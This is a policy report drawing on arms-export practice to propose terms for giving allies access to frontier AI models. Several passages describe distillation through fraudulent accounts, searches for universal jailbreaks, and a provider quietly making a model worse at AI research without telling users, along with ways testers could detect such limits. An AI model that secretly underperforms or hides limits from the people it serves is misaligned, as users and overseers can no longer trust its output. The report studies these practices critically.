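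An unfavorable finding therefore usually means that officials could not resolve their doubts about a sale, not that they found the weapon in the wrong hands. In 2024 they identified only four unauthorized retransfers among 123 unfavorable cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In 2022 they found three among 67 and documented no diversion, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, a trade newsletter. These numbers are small for a program that monitors sales to much of the world, but officials can miss a retransfer, particularly when the suspected company refuses to answer.

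### Targeted and random checks

Officials choose the sales that look most suspicious for checks. They look for warning signs in the application, take referrals from other agencies, and search a watch list that had grown to about 295,000 names by 2025. The law ties the monitoring of arms exports to standards for identifying high-risk exports. The lawyer Mark Jensen notes that the State Department stresses in its reports that the checks are not random.

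The share of checks closed as unfavorable gives little information about arms sales in general. In fiscal year 2021 the department started checks on 281 of 19,125 licenses and applications, or about 1 percent, and closed 77 checks as unfavorable. The true problem rate was about 0.4 percent if all the unchecked sales were fine, and 30 percent if they were as bad as the checked ones. The first figure is probably closer, given how officials choose which sales to check, but the data are not enough to confirm this.

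Checking a random sample of sales would let officials estimate how common problems are among all sales. Suppose they checked 300 sales chosen by lot and found problems with nine, or 3 percent. The rate among all sales would then very likely be between about 1 and 6 percent. But the same 300 checks might have found 90 problems if officials had aimed them at suspicious sales. Officials who want to catch violators should therefore target most of their checks, but they need a few random ones to learn what the targeting misses.

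Comparisons between years can also mislead. In Europe, the rate of unfavorable findings fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 22 percent in 2025. European companies may have become more reliable, or officials may have picked less suspicious cases to check. The State Department also changed its counting method in fiscal year 2019. Until then, it counted every application that a finding might indirectly affect, which it said could give false assurance. It now counts only applications with a direct bearing on the check.

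The Commerce Department, which would probably supervise access to frontier models, runs its own end-use checks and has similar trouble choosing them. In 2026 the department's Office of Inspector General audited the Bureau of Industry and Security's checks for illegal exports to Russia and Belarus and found weaknesses in how the bureau selected high-risk shipments, recorded and rated the results, and acted against suspected violators. The bureau accepted four of the inspector general's six recommendations. Adding checks on AI models to the bureau's workload without more staff would be unwise.

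### Golden Sentry

The Pentagon monitors government-to-government arms sales through its Golden Sentry program. Buyers must let American officials observe how they use the weapons and must answer questions about them, according to DSCA's *Golden Sentry End-Use Monitoring Program*. The officials need this commitment because foreign military bases are normally closed to outsiders.

Military staff at American embassies do most of the checking. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) reports that they must make at least one routine check every quarter, usually while visiting a base for another reason. One official noticed markings on vehicles that suggested the army had given them to an unapproved unit. Sensitive items such as certain missiles and night vision devices get enhanced monitoring, which means a yearly count by serial number and an inspection of the storage site. One official always checked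 the seals on missile containers and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken.

War makes such counts harder. A Pentagon inspector general found that by November 2024 the department had records for only 44 percent of the closely monitored items in Israel, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza, according to Defense News (2025). Investigators blamed a shortage of staff as well as the fighting. Early reviews in Ukraine found serious gaps, but The Intercept (2025) reports that compliance improved markedly once the United States added staff and expanded its checks. Since 2022 the Pentagon has also let partners in dangerous areas count their own weapons and report the results.

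GAO's harshest criticism was of how the government responded to possible violations. By February 2025 the Pentagon's tracking system listed 158 of them, most reported since 2019. The State Department is supposed to investigate them, but it had no required steps or deadlines, and 23 of the 53 open cases were more than three years old. In one case an adversary had obtained American equipment including an anti-tank missile. The tracking system listed the missile's serial number and showed the case as closed, but the official responsible told GAO he had not investigated it.

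The department reported three violations to Congress between 2019 and early 2025. The law requires a report as soon as a substantial violation "may have occurred", but officials usually waited until they had confirmed one. They could not show that they had considered reporting most of the other incidents. GAO studied 12 incidents more closely and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while the investigations were open. Some of the incidents may have been minor, so the sales were not necessarily wrong, but the officials approving them often could not have known how serious the incidents were.

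Embassy staff also had to guess what to report. Some preferred to fix a weak lock or an unsecured storeroom quietly, because a formal report might damage relations with the host country. Quiet fixes are sensible for problems like a weak lock, but they leave Washington without a record of repeated carelessness. The State Department agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, which include defining what counts as an incident, setting deadlines, and telling other agencies the outcome.

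GAO had found in 2022 a more basic limitation, that Golden Sentry's checks were not designed to find out whether buyers used weapons for the agreed purpose. Inspectors can easily count missiles in their containers, but they cannot tell where a helicopter has flown by seeing it in a hangar. Sale agreements can also be vague about purpose. When officials suspected one country of misusing an aircraft, the State Department found no violation because the agreement had not clearly limited the aircraft's use.

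### What counts as retransfer for a model

Inspectors can detect the transfer of a missile by counting, because the missile will be missing from the depot. But a recipient that copies model weights still has the original, so an inspector could visit the data center every year, find every file in place, and miss a copy in another country.

Inspectors would instead have to look for signs of copying. They could check who had entered the building and used the machines, how much data had left the network, and whether anyone had tampered with the equipment. A developer could also give each recipient a slightly different version of the weights to trace a leaked copy, although a thief might erase the differences by training the model further. None of these measures would recover the copy. Signed agreements also did not stop China from copying a Russian fighter it was licensed to build. A promise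 not to retransfer weights should therefore supplement physical security and encryption rather than replace them.

A customer with hosted access can pass on only the use of the model. An employee might share a password, a contractor might use the account for another client, or a company might resell access to someone the provider would have rejected. American officials had this kind of diversion in mind when they worried in June about a South Korean partner's links to China.

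Products built on a model are harder to classify. Suppose a French company uses a hosted American model in software that summarizes medical records, and sells the software to a hospital in Brazil. Under the arms rule for components, the company would need American consent, as the seller of the German vehicle did. If every such sale required consent, few companies would build on American models. It would be better to require consent only when the foreign customer can use the model for something beyond the product's purpose. Software that only summarizes records should not need consent, but selling a product that sends whatever the customer types to the model should count as giving access to the model itself.

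### Answers that contain controlled information

A model's answers can be sensitive even if the model itself is never transferred. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that information needed to design or make a weapon is controlled technical data whether an engineer or an AI model produced it. The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert on the arms regulations to test models from four leading American developers. In response to plain questions, with no attempt to trick it, each model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapons.

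The tests showed that this can happen but not how often, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were correct. Public information is also exempt from control, and models learn largely from public text. The article argues that a model can still combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and that an answer to one user is not a publication. Both points are plausible, and they show why a company cannot easily separate controlled answers from uncontrolled ones. An expert may need hours to decide whether a single document is controlled, and the result can depend on the reader's nationality.

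For an ally, the difficulty begins after it receives a model's answer. An exporter of weapons parts must state on the invoice that the parts are controlled, but a model's answer comes with no such warning. A Dutch engineer could paste the answer into an email to a colleague in India and unknowingly retransfer American technical data. The engineer's employer could not reasonably have prevented this, because neither the employer nor the provider knew that the answer was controlled.

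Just Security's article suggests that governments focus on the most dangerous fields instead of trying to control everything. For allied users, the provider could agree with both governments on a short list of weapons-related subjects. The model would refuse questions on these subjects from most accounts. It would answer approved defense users and clearly label each answer with restrictions on who may see it. The label could be wrong in borderline cases, but users would at least know when to ask.

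### Distillation

Distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities, not just individual answers. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) recounts Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese labs trained their models on answers to millions of requests made through thousands of fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns. In a memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios called the interfaces that software uses to access these models an "unprotected pipeline" for American intellectual property.

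Researchers disagree about how much the Chinese labs gained from distillation. Elbaum thinks it very likely explains a large part of their progress, because China has only about 15 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity, while the United States has roughly three-quarters. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. Chan credits Chinese labs with real innovations and lists other ways around the shortage of computing power, including more efficient models, smuggled chips and computers rented abroad. Those alternatives weaken Elbaum's inference, since a lab short of computing power need not have relied on distillation, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

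How strict a supplier should be with allies depends partly on how much a lab can gain from distillation. If distillation lets a lab nearly match the original model, one careless ally could give away much of what the supplier protects by keeping the weights. If the gains are modest, tight restrictions on allied researchers would do more harm than good. The known distillation campaigns relied on large numbers of false accounts. A ministry with 200 identified employees could hardly send millions of requests without the provider noticing, unless it spread them over many months.

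Training on a model's outputs also has ordinary uses. A hospital might have a frontier model label 10,000 old reports, then use those labels to train a small program to sort new ones. Arms law would treat the program as a product of the supplier's technology and require consent before the hospital shared it. For AI, consent should depend on what the new model can do. A program that only sorts reports doesn't threaten the supplier, but a general-purpose model trained on millions of answers may substitute for the original.

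### Duties an ally could accept

The arms rules suggest several duties for an allied organization that uses a restricted model over a network. These duties work best if the agreement defines them before anyone gets access.

| Arms practice | Duty for the AI user | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate naming the final user | Name each user and forbid sharing or resale | A named user can act for someone else |
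| Count by serial number | Let the provider record accounts, times and amount of use | The record does not show where answers go |
| Report of lost or misused weapons | Report defined incidents by a deadline | An ally may hide an incident to keep its access |
| Consent for products made from technical data | Ask before training a general-purpose model on outputs | A copied answer is hard to trace |

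The simplest duty is to name the users. The organization would give the provider a list of the people who need the model, including contractors, and take people off the list when they leave. Each user would log in with a physical key or something equally hard to share. If the organization is a private company, its government could also sign the agreement, as governments sometimes do for weapons. The provider could then complain to the government as well as the company, and the government would have a reason to demand a say in who gets access.

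A list of users' names raises a privacy issue when the users work for an intelligence agency. The agency could give each employee a numbered account and keep the names itself. The provider would still know that one person was behind each account, and the agency could identify that person if something went wrong.

Incident reports need clearer rules than the Pentagon's staff had. The agreement could list serious incidents, such as a stolen login, use by an unapproved person, or an attempt to extract answers in bulk, and require the ally to report them within 72 hours. Smaller lapses could go into a quarterly summary. One office on each side should handle the reports, record its decision, and tell the ally the result. Otherwise an ally could report a lapse, hear nothing for three years, and then have the lapse used against it in an unrelated dispute.

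An ally will report honestly only if it does not automatically lose access to the model by doing so. According to the Pentagon's tracker, foreign partners reported 15 of the 158 arms incidents themselves. A supplier could encourage self-reporting by closing only the affected account when an ally reports a problem promptly, and suspending the whole organization when it has concealed the problem.

The provider should combine targeted and random checks. Software could flag warning signs, such as logins from two countries within an hour or a sudden jump in requests. Each quarter the provider could also pick a few accounts at random and ask the organization to confirm who used them and for what project. The provider should publish the two sets of results separately, so that nobody mistakes the problem rate among suspicious accounts for the rate among all users.

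### Who may read the logs

A provider that reads an ally's questions to a model may learn much more about the ally than an inspector who counts its night vision devices. If a cybersecurity agency uses the model to find flaws in its country's power grid, the log of its questions contains a list of those flaws. A finance ministry's questions could reveal a tax plan before parliament hears of it, and a hospital's could include patients' names and illnesses.

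Even an honest provider can be a risk. Hackers could steal its logs, and American courts can order an American company to hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad. An ally negotiating a trade deal with Washington would not want its preparations on a server that the other side could search. Companies have a similar objection, since an AI developer might one day compete with them.

Full access to AI logs would be more intrusive than the inspections suppliers can cite as precedent, in which allies let foreign officials check weapons on their bases. Golden Sentry's inspectors examine the equipment and its storage, but they do not read the orders of the soldiers who use it. Full logs would let a supplier monitor the purpose of every use, which arms inspectors have never been able to do. A supplier worried about misuse would want this ability, but a sovereign government might refuse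 access because of it.

The two sides could divide the records. The provider would keep the information it needs to spot shared accounts and distillation, such as the account number, time and length of each request. The text of questions and answers would be stored in the ally's country, encrypted with keys that the ally holds. If the provider's software raised an alarm, the ally's auditor would read the relevant text first and report what it found. In serious cases, an American official could read the text alongside the auditor but could not take a copy.

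Even under this arrangement, the text must pass through the provider's machines before it reaches the ally's store, because the model can only answer a question that its computers can read. The provider would have to promise not to keep the text, and the ally would need an independent inspector to verify this. Some providers may insist on holding text briefly to detect dangerous requests. If they deleted all unflagged text after a short, fixed period, that would limit the damage from a theft or a court order.

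Relying on the ally's auditor is risky because a government that misused the model could tell its auditor to find nothing. The provider would still have its own record of accounts and request volumes, which the ally could not alter. The provider could not prove misuse from that record, but it could notice a discrepancy, such as 50,000 requests when the ally had explained only 50.

An ally may be unwilling to share even this much about its most secret work. The Pentagon has agreements to run frontier models on classified networks with no connection to the internet, and an allied defense ministry might want the same. The provider would then see no logs, so the ally would have to keep them itself and let cleared American inspectors visit. Golden Sentry works in much the same way today, and this arrangement would likewise depend on access and staff. A supplier should offer it only to an ally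 it would trust with the weights, because the weights would be on the ally's machines.

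## Quality assurance and export versions

An allied ministry that runs a frontier model on its own closed network needs to know that it has the right model. The developer may have tested one version and installed another, or the ministry's staff may have switched off a filter by mistake. Arms makers and their customers worry about similar errors when a second factory starts building a weapon, and they have standard ways of checking the result. Suppliers also deliberately sell some customers a weaker weapon than their own forces use.

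### How buyers check a new factory

Buyers often begin by testing an early example from the production line, which American officials call the first article. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *First Article Testing and Approval* rules allow a purchasing officer to require this test when a company has not supplied the product before, has changed its process, or has stopped production for a long time. The company or a government laboratory does the testing. If the company buys materials or starts production before the officer approves the results in writing, it normally does so at its own risk. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on American defense purchasing, companies repeat the tests when a second supplier starts making the product, as happens in co-production.

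The officer must weigh the test's cost and delay against the risk of skipping it. Products normally sold commercially are usually exempt, so an American agency could buy an ordinary AI subscription without the test, even though AI companies change their products far more often than tank makers do.

A successful test is weak evidence about later tanks if the factory then changes the design. Manufacturers therefore keep an exact record of the approved design and allow changes only with permission, a practice called configuration control. In American contracts, an officer who wants different drawings after a first-article test must formally change the contract rather than make the change in the approval notice.

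Audits cover how the factory works, for example whether staff calibrate their instruments and can trace a faulty part to its batch. The supplier may also sign a certificate of conformity, which NATO's *AQAP-2131* defines as the supplier's own statement that the product meets the contract. The report that an AI developer publishes with a new model, often called a system card, has the same weakness as the certificate because the seller writes it.

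A buyer cannot easily post inspectors to every foreign factory, so NATO members inspect for one another. The United States has ratified their agreement, STANAG 4107, according to *Foreign governments*, a section of the Pentagon's purchasing rules (DFARS). Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reproduced the current text in *NATO Mutual Government Quality Assurance (GQA) Process* (2025) when it adopted the procedure as its own military standard.

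Suppose Norway buys a missile part from an Italian factory. Norwegian officials list what might go wrong, such as poor heat treatment leaving the part brittle. They score each risk's likelihood and impact and multiply the two to help decide whether to ask Italy for an inspection. Italy may accept all or part of the request, or refuse it. If it accepts, an Italian inspector plans checks around the heat treatment, reports any faults, and sends Norway a final report. Norway usually knows more about how much a brittle part would matter, while Italy usually knows more about how likely the factory is to make one.

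The buyer and the supplier, not the Italian inspector, decide whether to accept the part for Norway and certify that the missile is safe. NATO reserves the inspection service for its members and agencies, so Ukraine can adopt the procedure but needs separate agreements to get inspections. Japan and Australia would also need them.

### American tanks from an Egyptian factory

Co-production can disappoint a buyer in ways that inspection cannot prevent. In 1988 the United States agreed to let Egypt assemble M1A1 tanks at a new factory near Cairo, paid for largely with American military aid. GAO (1993) compared the cost of co-producing the 524 planned tanks in Egypt with the cost of sending them complete from the United States.

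| | Complete American tanks | Assembly in Egypt, if the factory also does other work | Assembly in Egypt, with no other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $1.9 billion | $2.7 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Cost per tank | $3.6 million | $5.2 million | $6.0 million |

Egypt had wanted to become self-sufficient in making tanks. The program had six stages, in which Egyptian workers would build a growing share of each tank. By July 1993 they had finished only the first stage, assembling about 75 tanks from American kits. Estimated costs had risen by $311 million the year before, and Egypt and the US Army saved money by canceling American funding for technology transfer in the last four stages, which American experts said were to include the significant transfers. The United States had kept control of the special armor, fire-control system, engine and transmission from the start. Egypt was learning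 to make spare parts such as road wheels and track.

The Egyptian army had not accepted any of the 75 tanks. It had agreed on a price with the ministry that ran the factory, but the two were still arguing over the warranty. Warranties are harder to settle in co-production than in an ordinary purchase because a fault could come from an American part or from Egyptian assembly.

Egyptian officials objected to GAO's calculation. They hoped to build 1,500 tanks, which would lower the factory cost per tank, but GAO called this speculative. Egypt later requested more kits, 100 according to Inside Defense and another 125 according to Army Technology. Designing and building the factory cost $755 million, which is about $1.4 million per tank for the original 524 tanks, or about $1 million per tank for 749. The officials were therefore partly right, although the Egyptian tanks would still have cost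 more than complete American ones.

An AI agreement should settle who is responsible for faults, as a warranty would, before anyone uses the model. If a model that an ally has fine-tuned gives a hospital dangerous advice, the developer will blame the fine-tuning and the ally will blame the original model. The developer should keep the original version available so that a tester can ask both versions the same questions and see whether the fault existed before the fine-tuning.

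### Confirming that an ally has the tested model

A factory's five-hundredth tank may be worse than its first. Model weights don't have this problem because an accurate copy is identical to the original. The risk comes mostly from the other things that affect a user's answers: the provider's standing instructions to the model, the filters that screen requests, the tools the model can use, and settings that trade accuracy for speed. An agreement should record all of these for the version that testers evaluated.

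Such a record can go out of date quickly. Within about three weeks of launching Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic changed how it limited help with AI research and added a filter against the method that Amazon's researchers had found, but it kept the product's name. A customer who had tested the product on June 9 would not have known how often the July version refused harmless requests.

If the weights are in an allied data center, its staff can compute their digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and compare it with the fingerprint of the tested version. A match does not prove that the filters are running, so an inspector should also send requests that the system ought to block. The ally's AI security institute could do both checks for the American side, much as the Italian inspector works for Norway.

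With hosted access, the model usually runs on machines in the United States, and the obvious inspector is the Commerce Department's AI testing center. NATO's inspection system works partly because Italy has little reason to want Norway's missile to be worse than the contract requires. But the US government might have asked for the ally's version of a model to be weaker. An ally can reasonably rely on American inspectors to find accidental faults, but it needs its own tests to look for deliberate limits.

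Neither side can afford a full evaluation after every small change. The first-article rules suggest a way to decide what to retest.

| Change to the AI system | Nearest arms case | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy with the same settings | Another tank from the same line | Fingerprint, and a few requests that the filters should block |
| Move to another company's data center | Second manufacturing source | The same checks, plus a sample of the ally's ordinary tasks |
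| New filter or standing instructions | Changed process | Dangerous requests, and harmless ones that resemble them |
| Fine-tuning | Changed specification | Dangerous abilities, refusals, the ally's tasks, and leaks of training data |
| New model | New product | Everything |

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the old fingerprint no longer matches and the earlier test results may not apply. Even training on harmless documents can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. But a second hospital that uses an identical tuned system should not have to repeat all the tests. Similarly, American purchasing officers can waive a first-article test when a company has already delivered the same product successfully.

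National AI security institutes can do much of this work. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a general method of defeating the safeguards, without finding one. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Institutes can also measure dangerous abilities and check whether a model still performs as it did in earlier tests. But without the provider's help, they cannot see which weights are on a remote server or confirm that a hospital's account is treated the same as their own.

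The United States Studies Centre, a research center in Sydney, argues that independent experts should evaluate models when officials suspect users can bypass the safeguards. It suggests that Australia's new AI Safety Institute and its counterparts could contribute, so that governments restrict models only on verifiable evidence. The institutes need dependable access to the models to do this. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it first, so an ally that wants testing by its own institute should require it in the agreement.

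### The F-16/79 and the F-22

An exported weapon can meet every contract requirement and still be weaker than the supplier's own. President Jimmy Carter barred American companies from developing weapons only for export, but made an exception for a fighter in January 1980. According to Blose's *US Arms Transfer Policy and the F-X*, the aircraft's cost and performance had to fall between those of the F-5E, an older and simpler fighter, and the F-16. It should be able to defend a country's airspace into the 1990s but have too little range and payload to rank with the most advanced American fighters. The companies had to pay for development themselves.

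General Dynamics produced the F-16/79 for about $20 million by fitting the F-16 with an older, heavier and less powerful engine. *The Export Fighter Program* (Kelly, 1986), a study by an Air Force colonel, found that the F-16/79 had about a fifth less thrust and range than the F-16 and could carry about a quarter less. Northrop spent far more on a competitor, the F-5G, later renamed the F-20. The US government approved 42 countries as possible customers for the two aircraft, but none had placed a firm order by 1986.

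Venezuela test-flew the F-16/79 and then asked for the standard F-16. Jordan turned down the F-5G, and an official at its embassy in Washington said the country had to look for "quality rather than quantity". By then the Reagan administration had sold Pakistan 40 F-16s. Kelly argues that once some countries had the better fighter, others asked for it partly to find out whether Washington valued them as highly. Australian Aviation's *The FX Fighters* likewise predicted that buyers would ask why they should settle for a "detuned" F-16.

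Pride was only part of the reason the F-20 failed. Northrop had expected Taiwan to buy about 150 F-5Gs, as the plane was first called, but the Reagan administration refused to sell them because it wanted better relations with China. The savings were also modest, since Northrop offered the F-20 to the US Air Force for $15 million when an F-16 cost $19 million. Northrop's earlier F-5 fighters had sold some 2,500 aircraft to 30 countries because they were cheap, reliable and easy to maintain. Allies may accept a less capable weapon when it has other advantages.

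Congress banned exports of the F-22 stealth fighter in a provision it first passed in the late 1990s. Hebert (2008) reported that Australia, Japan and Israel were still interested in buying it. In *Potential F-22 Raptor Export to Japan* (2009), the Congressional Research Service expected Japan to want the US Air Force's version or a similar one, and the Pentagon to prefer a less capable one.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raising Hope with the Rising Sun* cites a Reuters report that Japan was prepared to pay to modify the F-22 for export. But the manufacturer had not designed the aircraft to be exported. Norton Schwartz, the head of the US Air Force, said that making it suitable for release would be very expensive, according to the magazine's *On F-22s for Japan*. The export ban stayed in place, and Japan later bought the F-35, a multinational project from the start.

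Venezuela and Jordan did not want a weaker fighter, while Japan seemed willing to pay extra for one. They probably differed because of what other countries could get. A modified F-22 would still have been better than anything Japan's neighbors could buy, but an F-16/79 would have been worse than Pakistan's F-16s. Japan never had to sign a contract, so its offer is weaker evidence than a purchase. Still, an ally offered a restricted AI model will probably want to know who else has the full one.

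### Anti-tamper protection

Removing a capability from an export version achieves little if the buyer can restore it. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) directive defines anti-tamper protection as engineering that prevents or delays attempts to exploit critical technology in a weapon, for example by taking the weapon apart to copy or alter the technology. A designer might encrypt a missile's software, or make a chip erase itself when someone opens its case. The policy covers government sales, commercial sales and joint programs that involve critical technology. People outside the weapon's program must evaluate the protection, and the Air Force must confirm before export that it meets requirements.

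These rules depend on staff correctly deciding what needs protecting. GAO found in 2008 that the Pentagon lacked department-wide direction for its anti-tamper policy and that program managers had trouble identifying critical technologies.

A restricted model needs the same kind of protection if its weights are on an ally's machines. Encryption and secure chips can make its safeguards harder to remove. The Department of Defense's *What Is Anti Tamper* page also lists detecting tampering and responding to it, so a system might record an attempt to open a server and stop running the model. The ally should know about this response before connecting the model to a hospital or power grid, since a false alarm could shut down the service.

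Delaying an adversary is in one respect more useful for AI than for fighters, because a fighter may serve for 40 years while a frontier model can fall behind in months. An adversary who needs a year to extract the weights gets an old model, though it may still be good enough to attack computers with known, unpatched flaws.

### Restricted versions of frontier models

AI developers can make restricted versions of their products far more cheaply than aircraft companies can. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have the same underlying model. In Fable 5, according to Anthropic, separate AI systems screen for requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and requests from customers who seem to be distilling the model. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers these requests instead, and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5 launched without the cyber safeguards.

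| Version | Intended users | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The public | An older model answers requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry |
| Fable 5 for biology | A few life science researchers | Cyber safeguards remain |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Cyber safeguards lifted |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Users of an OpenAI cyber model | Level of access depends on the user and the purpose |
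| OpenAI's reported two-track offer | The public, and vetted government and infrastructure users | The public version has stronger safeguards |

The F-16/79's weaker engine affected every flight, whereas the effect of Fable 5's safeguards depends on what an ally uses the model for. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions fell back to the older model, but this average is a poor measure of what a particular ally loses. A ministry that drafts letters might never notice a difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A cybersecurity agency could have much of its work blocked, since the safeguards kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks in Anthropic's tests. Medical researchers also lose a lot, because most biology and chemistry requests go to the older model.

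OpenAI also varies access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model by user and purpose, according to the United States Studies Centre. OpenAI reportedly made a broader offer in April 2026, when it briefed Five Eyes officials in Washington. Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Reportedly Pitched Five Eyes Officials on a Two-Track AI Access Model*, citing Axios, describes a version with the usual safeguards for the public and a more permissive one for vetted government agencies and critical infrastructure operators. The account relies on unnamed sources, and OpenAI had not confirmed it.

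If the report is accurate, OpenAI would give an approved British agency more access than an ordinary American company. By contrast, the F-16/79 was meant for foreign buyers, while the US Air Force kept the F-16. Allies will probably accept a distinction based on the user's job more easily than one based on nationality, provided that their agencies can qualify on the same terms as American ones. They could not in June 2026, when the Commerce Department at first restored access to Mythos 5 only for listed American organizations. Australia had already waited two months for the earlier Mythos Preview.

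Kelly recommended that American forces fly small numbers of any future export fighter, to show foreign buyers that it was not second-rate. An AI supplier can do this more easily. If American hospitals and civilian agencies use the same safeguarded model as those in allied countries, the allies can be more confident that the safeguards are meant to prevent misuse rather than to preserve an American advantage.

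### Limits that users cannot see

An AI customer sees only a model's answers, so it may not know that the provider has limited its version, whereas a buyer of the F-16/79 knew that the jet had a different engine. For example, the system card for Anthropic's Fable 5 disclosed at launch that the company would make the model less effective at helping to develop frontier AI models, without telling users when it did so. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage, which gives AI chip design as one example. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

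After an outcry, Anthropic promised to make the limits visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its statement, which said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Zvi) also quotes the developer team's practical reason for hiding the limits. According to the team, users can probe a visible safeguard to find what it lets through, so it takes longer to make robust, whereas an invisible one can target fewer requests.

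Anthropic disclosed the limits in a public document, and there is no evidence that it weakened the model for any allied government. But Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that a provider could make other hidden changes in the same way, without changing the model's training goals. The provider could apply them to one country's accounts, or only during trade negotiations.

An ally would have trouble finding such a limit by accident. If it affected 3 requests in 10,000, the share Anthropic estimated, a tester who sent 1,000 ordinary requests would have about a 26 percent chance of triggering it at least once, and would need to send about 10,000 for a 95 percent chance. Even then, the tester might dismiss a poor answer, because models sometimes give poor answers anyway.

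Testing the right subject helps, but the tester also needs something to compare the answers with. If the full model solves 80 percent of a set of difficult tasks and the ally's version solves 70 percent, a tester would need to try about 300 tasks on each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The ally can easily run 300 tasks on its own version but may have no access to the full one.

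An agreement could address part of this by requiring disclosure. The provider would give the ally a written list of every limit that applies to the ally's version but not to comparable American users, and would report changes before they take effect. Users should be told when an older model answers their request, as Fable 5's users are for cybersecurity requests. If publishing a limit would help attackers avoid it, the provider could disclose the details confidentially to the ally's AI security institute. The agency using the model would at least know that the limit exists and what kind of work it affects.

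The ally also needs a way to check the list. Its institute could write a private set of tasks and run them on the ally's version through an ordinary agency account, so that the provider does not recognize the test. The institute could then run the same tasks on the full model at a secure site in the United States, under American supervision, and take home only the scores. If Washington refused to give foreign testers access to the full model, the Commerce Department's testing center could run the tasks and report the scores, but the ally would have to trust the government that may have ordered the limit.

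Repeated tests are hard to keep secret. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and similar models for 30 days. It promises not to train on this data, but its staff could identify a test from the logs. The institute should therefore replace some of its tasks each time and test at irregular intervals.

The agreement must also specify what happens if the scores differ. The provider might have a good explanation, such as a temporary fault or a new filter that also affects Americans, so it could have a week to explain the difference or restore the earlier performance. If it did neither, the ally could stop paying and leave the contract. If the US government had ordered a secret limit, the provider might not be free to explain. The ally would then know only that its model had become weaker, but it could stop using the model for work that depends on the missing ability.

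## Supplier control after delivery and the risk of being cut off

An AI provider that can quietly weaken an ally's model can also withdraw it. Arms suppliers have a similar power that works more slowly. They cannot take back a fighter after delivery, but they can stop providing the support it needs to keep flying.

### What a delivered fighter still needs

Twenty countries have signed on to the program for Lockheed Martin's F-35 stealth fighter. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* reports that foreign users still depend heavily on the United States after delivery. Their spare parts come through a supply chain that American companies largely control. They must also send many electronic components to approved facilities for maintenance, because the manufacturers seal these components to protect the technology inside and nobody in the user's country knows how to repair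 them.

Pilots also need mission data files, which describe enemy radars and missiles. The aircraft uses them to recognize threats and plot the route where radar is least likely to detect it. A US Air Force unit prepares and tests the files for 11 countries, including Britain, Japan and Australia, and American policy bars those countries from running independent tests outside the United States. Finally, software updates fix faults and let the aircraft carry new weapons.

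No government has published how long an F-35 fleet would last without each kind of support. The times below are rough estimates, and their order is more reliable than their lengths.

| What the supplier stops | When aircraft stop flying | When they become less useful in war |
|---|---|---|
| Spare parts | Weeks to months, as stocks run out | At the same pace |
| Maintenance at approved facilities | Months, as sealed components fail | Somewhat sooner, as stealth coatings wear |
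| Software updates | Years | Gradually, as new weapons and threats appear |
| Mission data | They can keep flying | As soon as the enemy moves or changes its radars |

If the United States cut off support for a country's F-35s, the loss of spare parts would affect flying first, because parts are short even with full American support. GAO reported in 2026 that the share of time F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025, and it lists a lack of parts among the program's problems. A country without supplies could take parts from some aircraft to keep others flying, but only for a while. The loss of mission data updates would affect flying last, but in a war it could matter before any other loss, because a pilot with outdated information on enemy radars may fly into range of one.

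Older weapons can keep working much longer after a cutoff. Iran kept some of its American F-14 fighters flying for decades after the United States ended support in 1979, partly with smuggled and homemade parts. According to TWZ, smuggling F-35 parts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. A buyer can also negotiate some independence. Israel is the only F-35 user allowed to operate outside the American logistics network, install its own software and do all its own heavy maintenance, although it still needs parts from abroad.

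### Turkey's removal from the F-35 program

Turkey joined the F-35's development in 2002 and planned to buy 100 of the aircraft. It also decided to buy the S-400, a Russian air defense system designed to shoot down aircraft like the F-35. American officials feared that an S-400 operating near F-35s would collect data that could help Russia detect the jets, and from early 2017 they told Turkey that it could not have both.

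In June 2019 Acting Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan wrote to Turkey's defense minister that Turkish pilots would have to leave their American training by July 31 unless Turkey dropped its purchase of the S-400, according to the US Department of Defense's *DOD Sets Date to Begin 'Unwinding' Turkey From F-35 Program* (2019). Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of weapons buying, said that none of the steps was irreversible. Turkey accepted the first S-400 equipment on July 12, and five days later the United States announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 program. Lord said the other countries in the program agreed with the decision, according to the US Department of Defense's *U.S. Begins Process of 'Unwinding' Turkey From F-35 Program* (2019).

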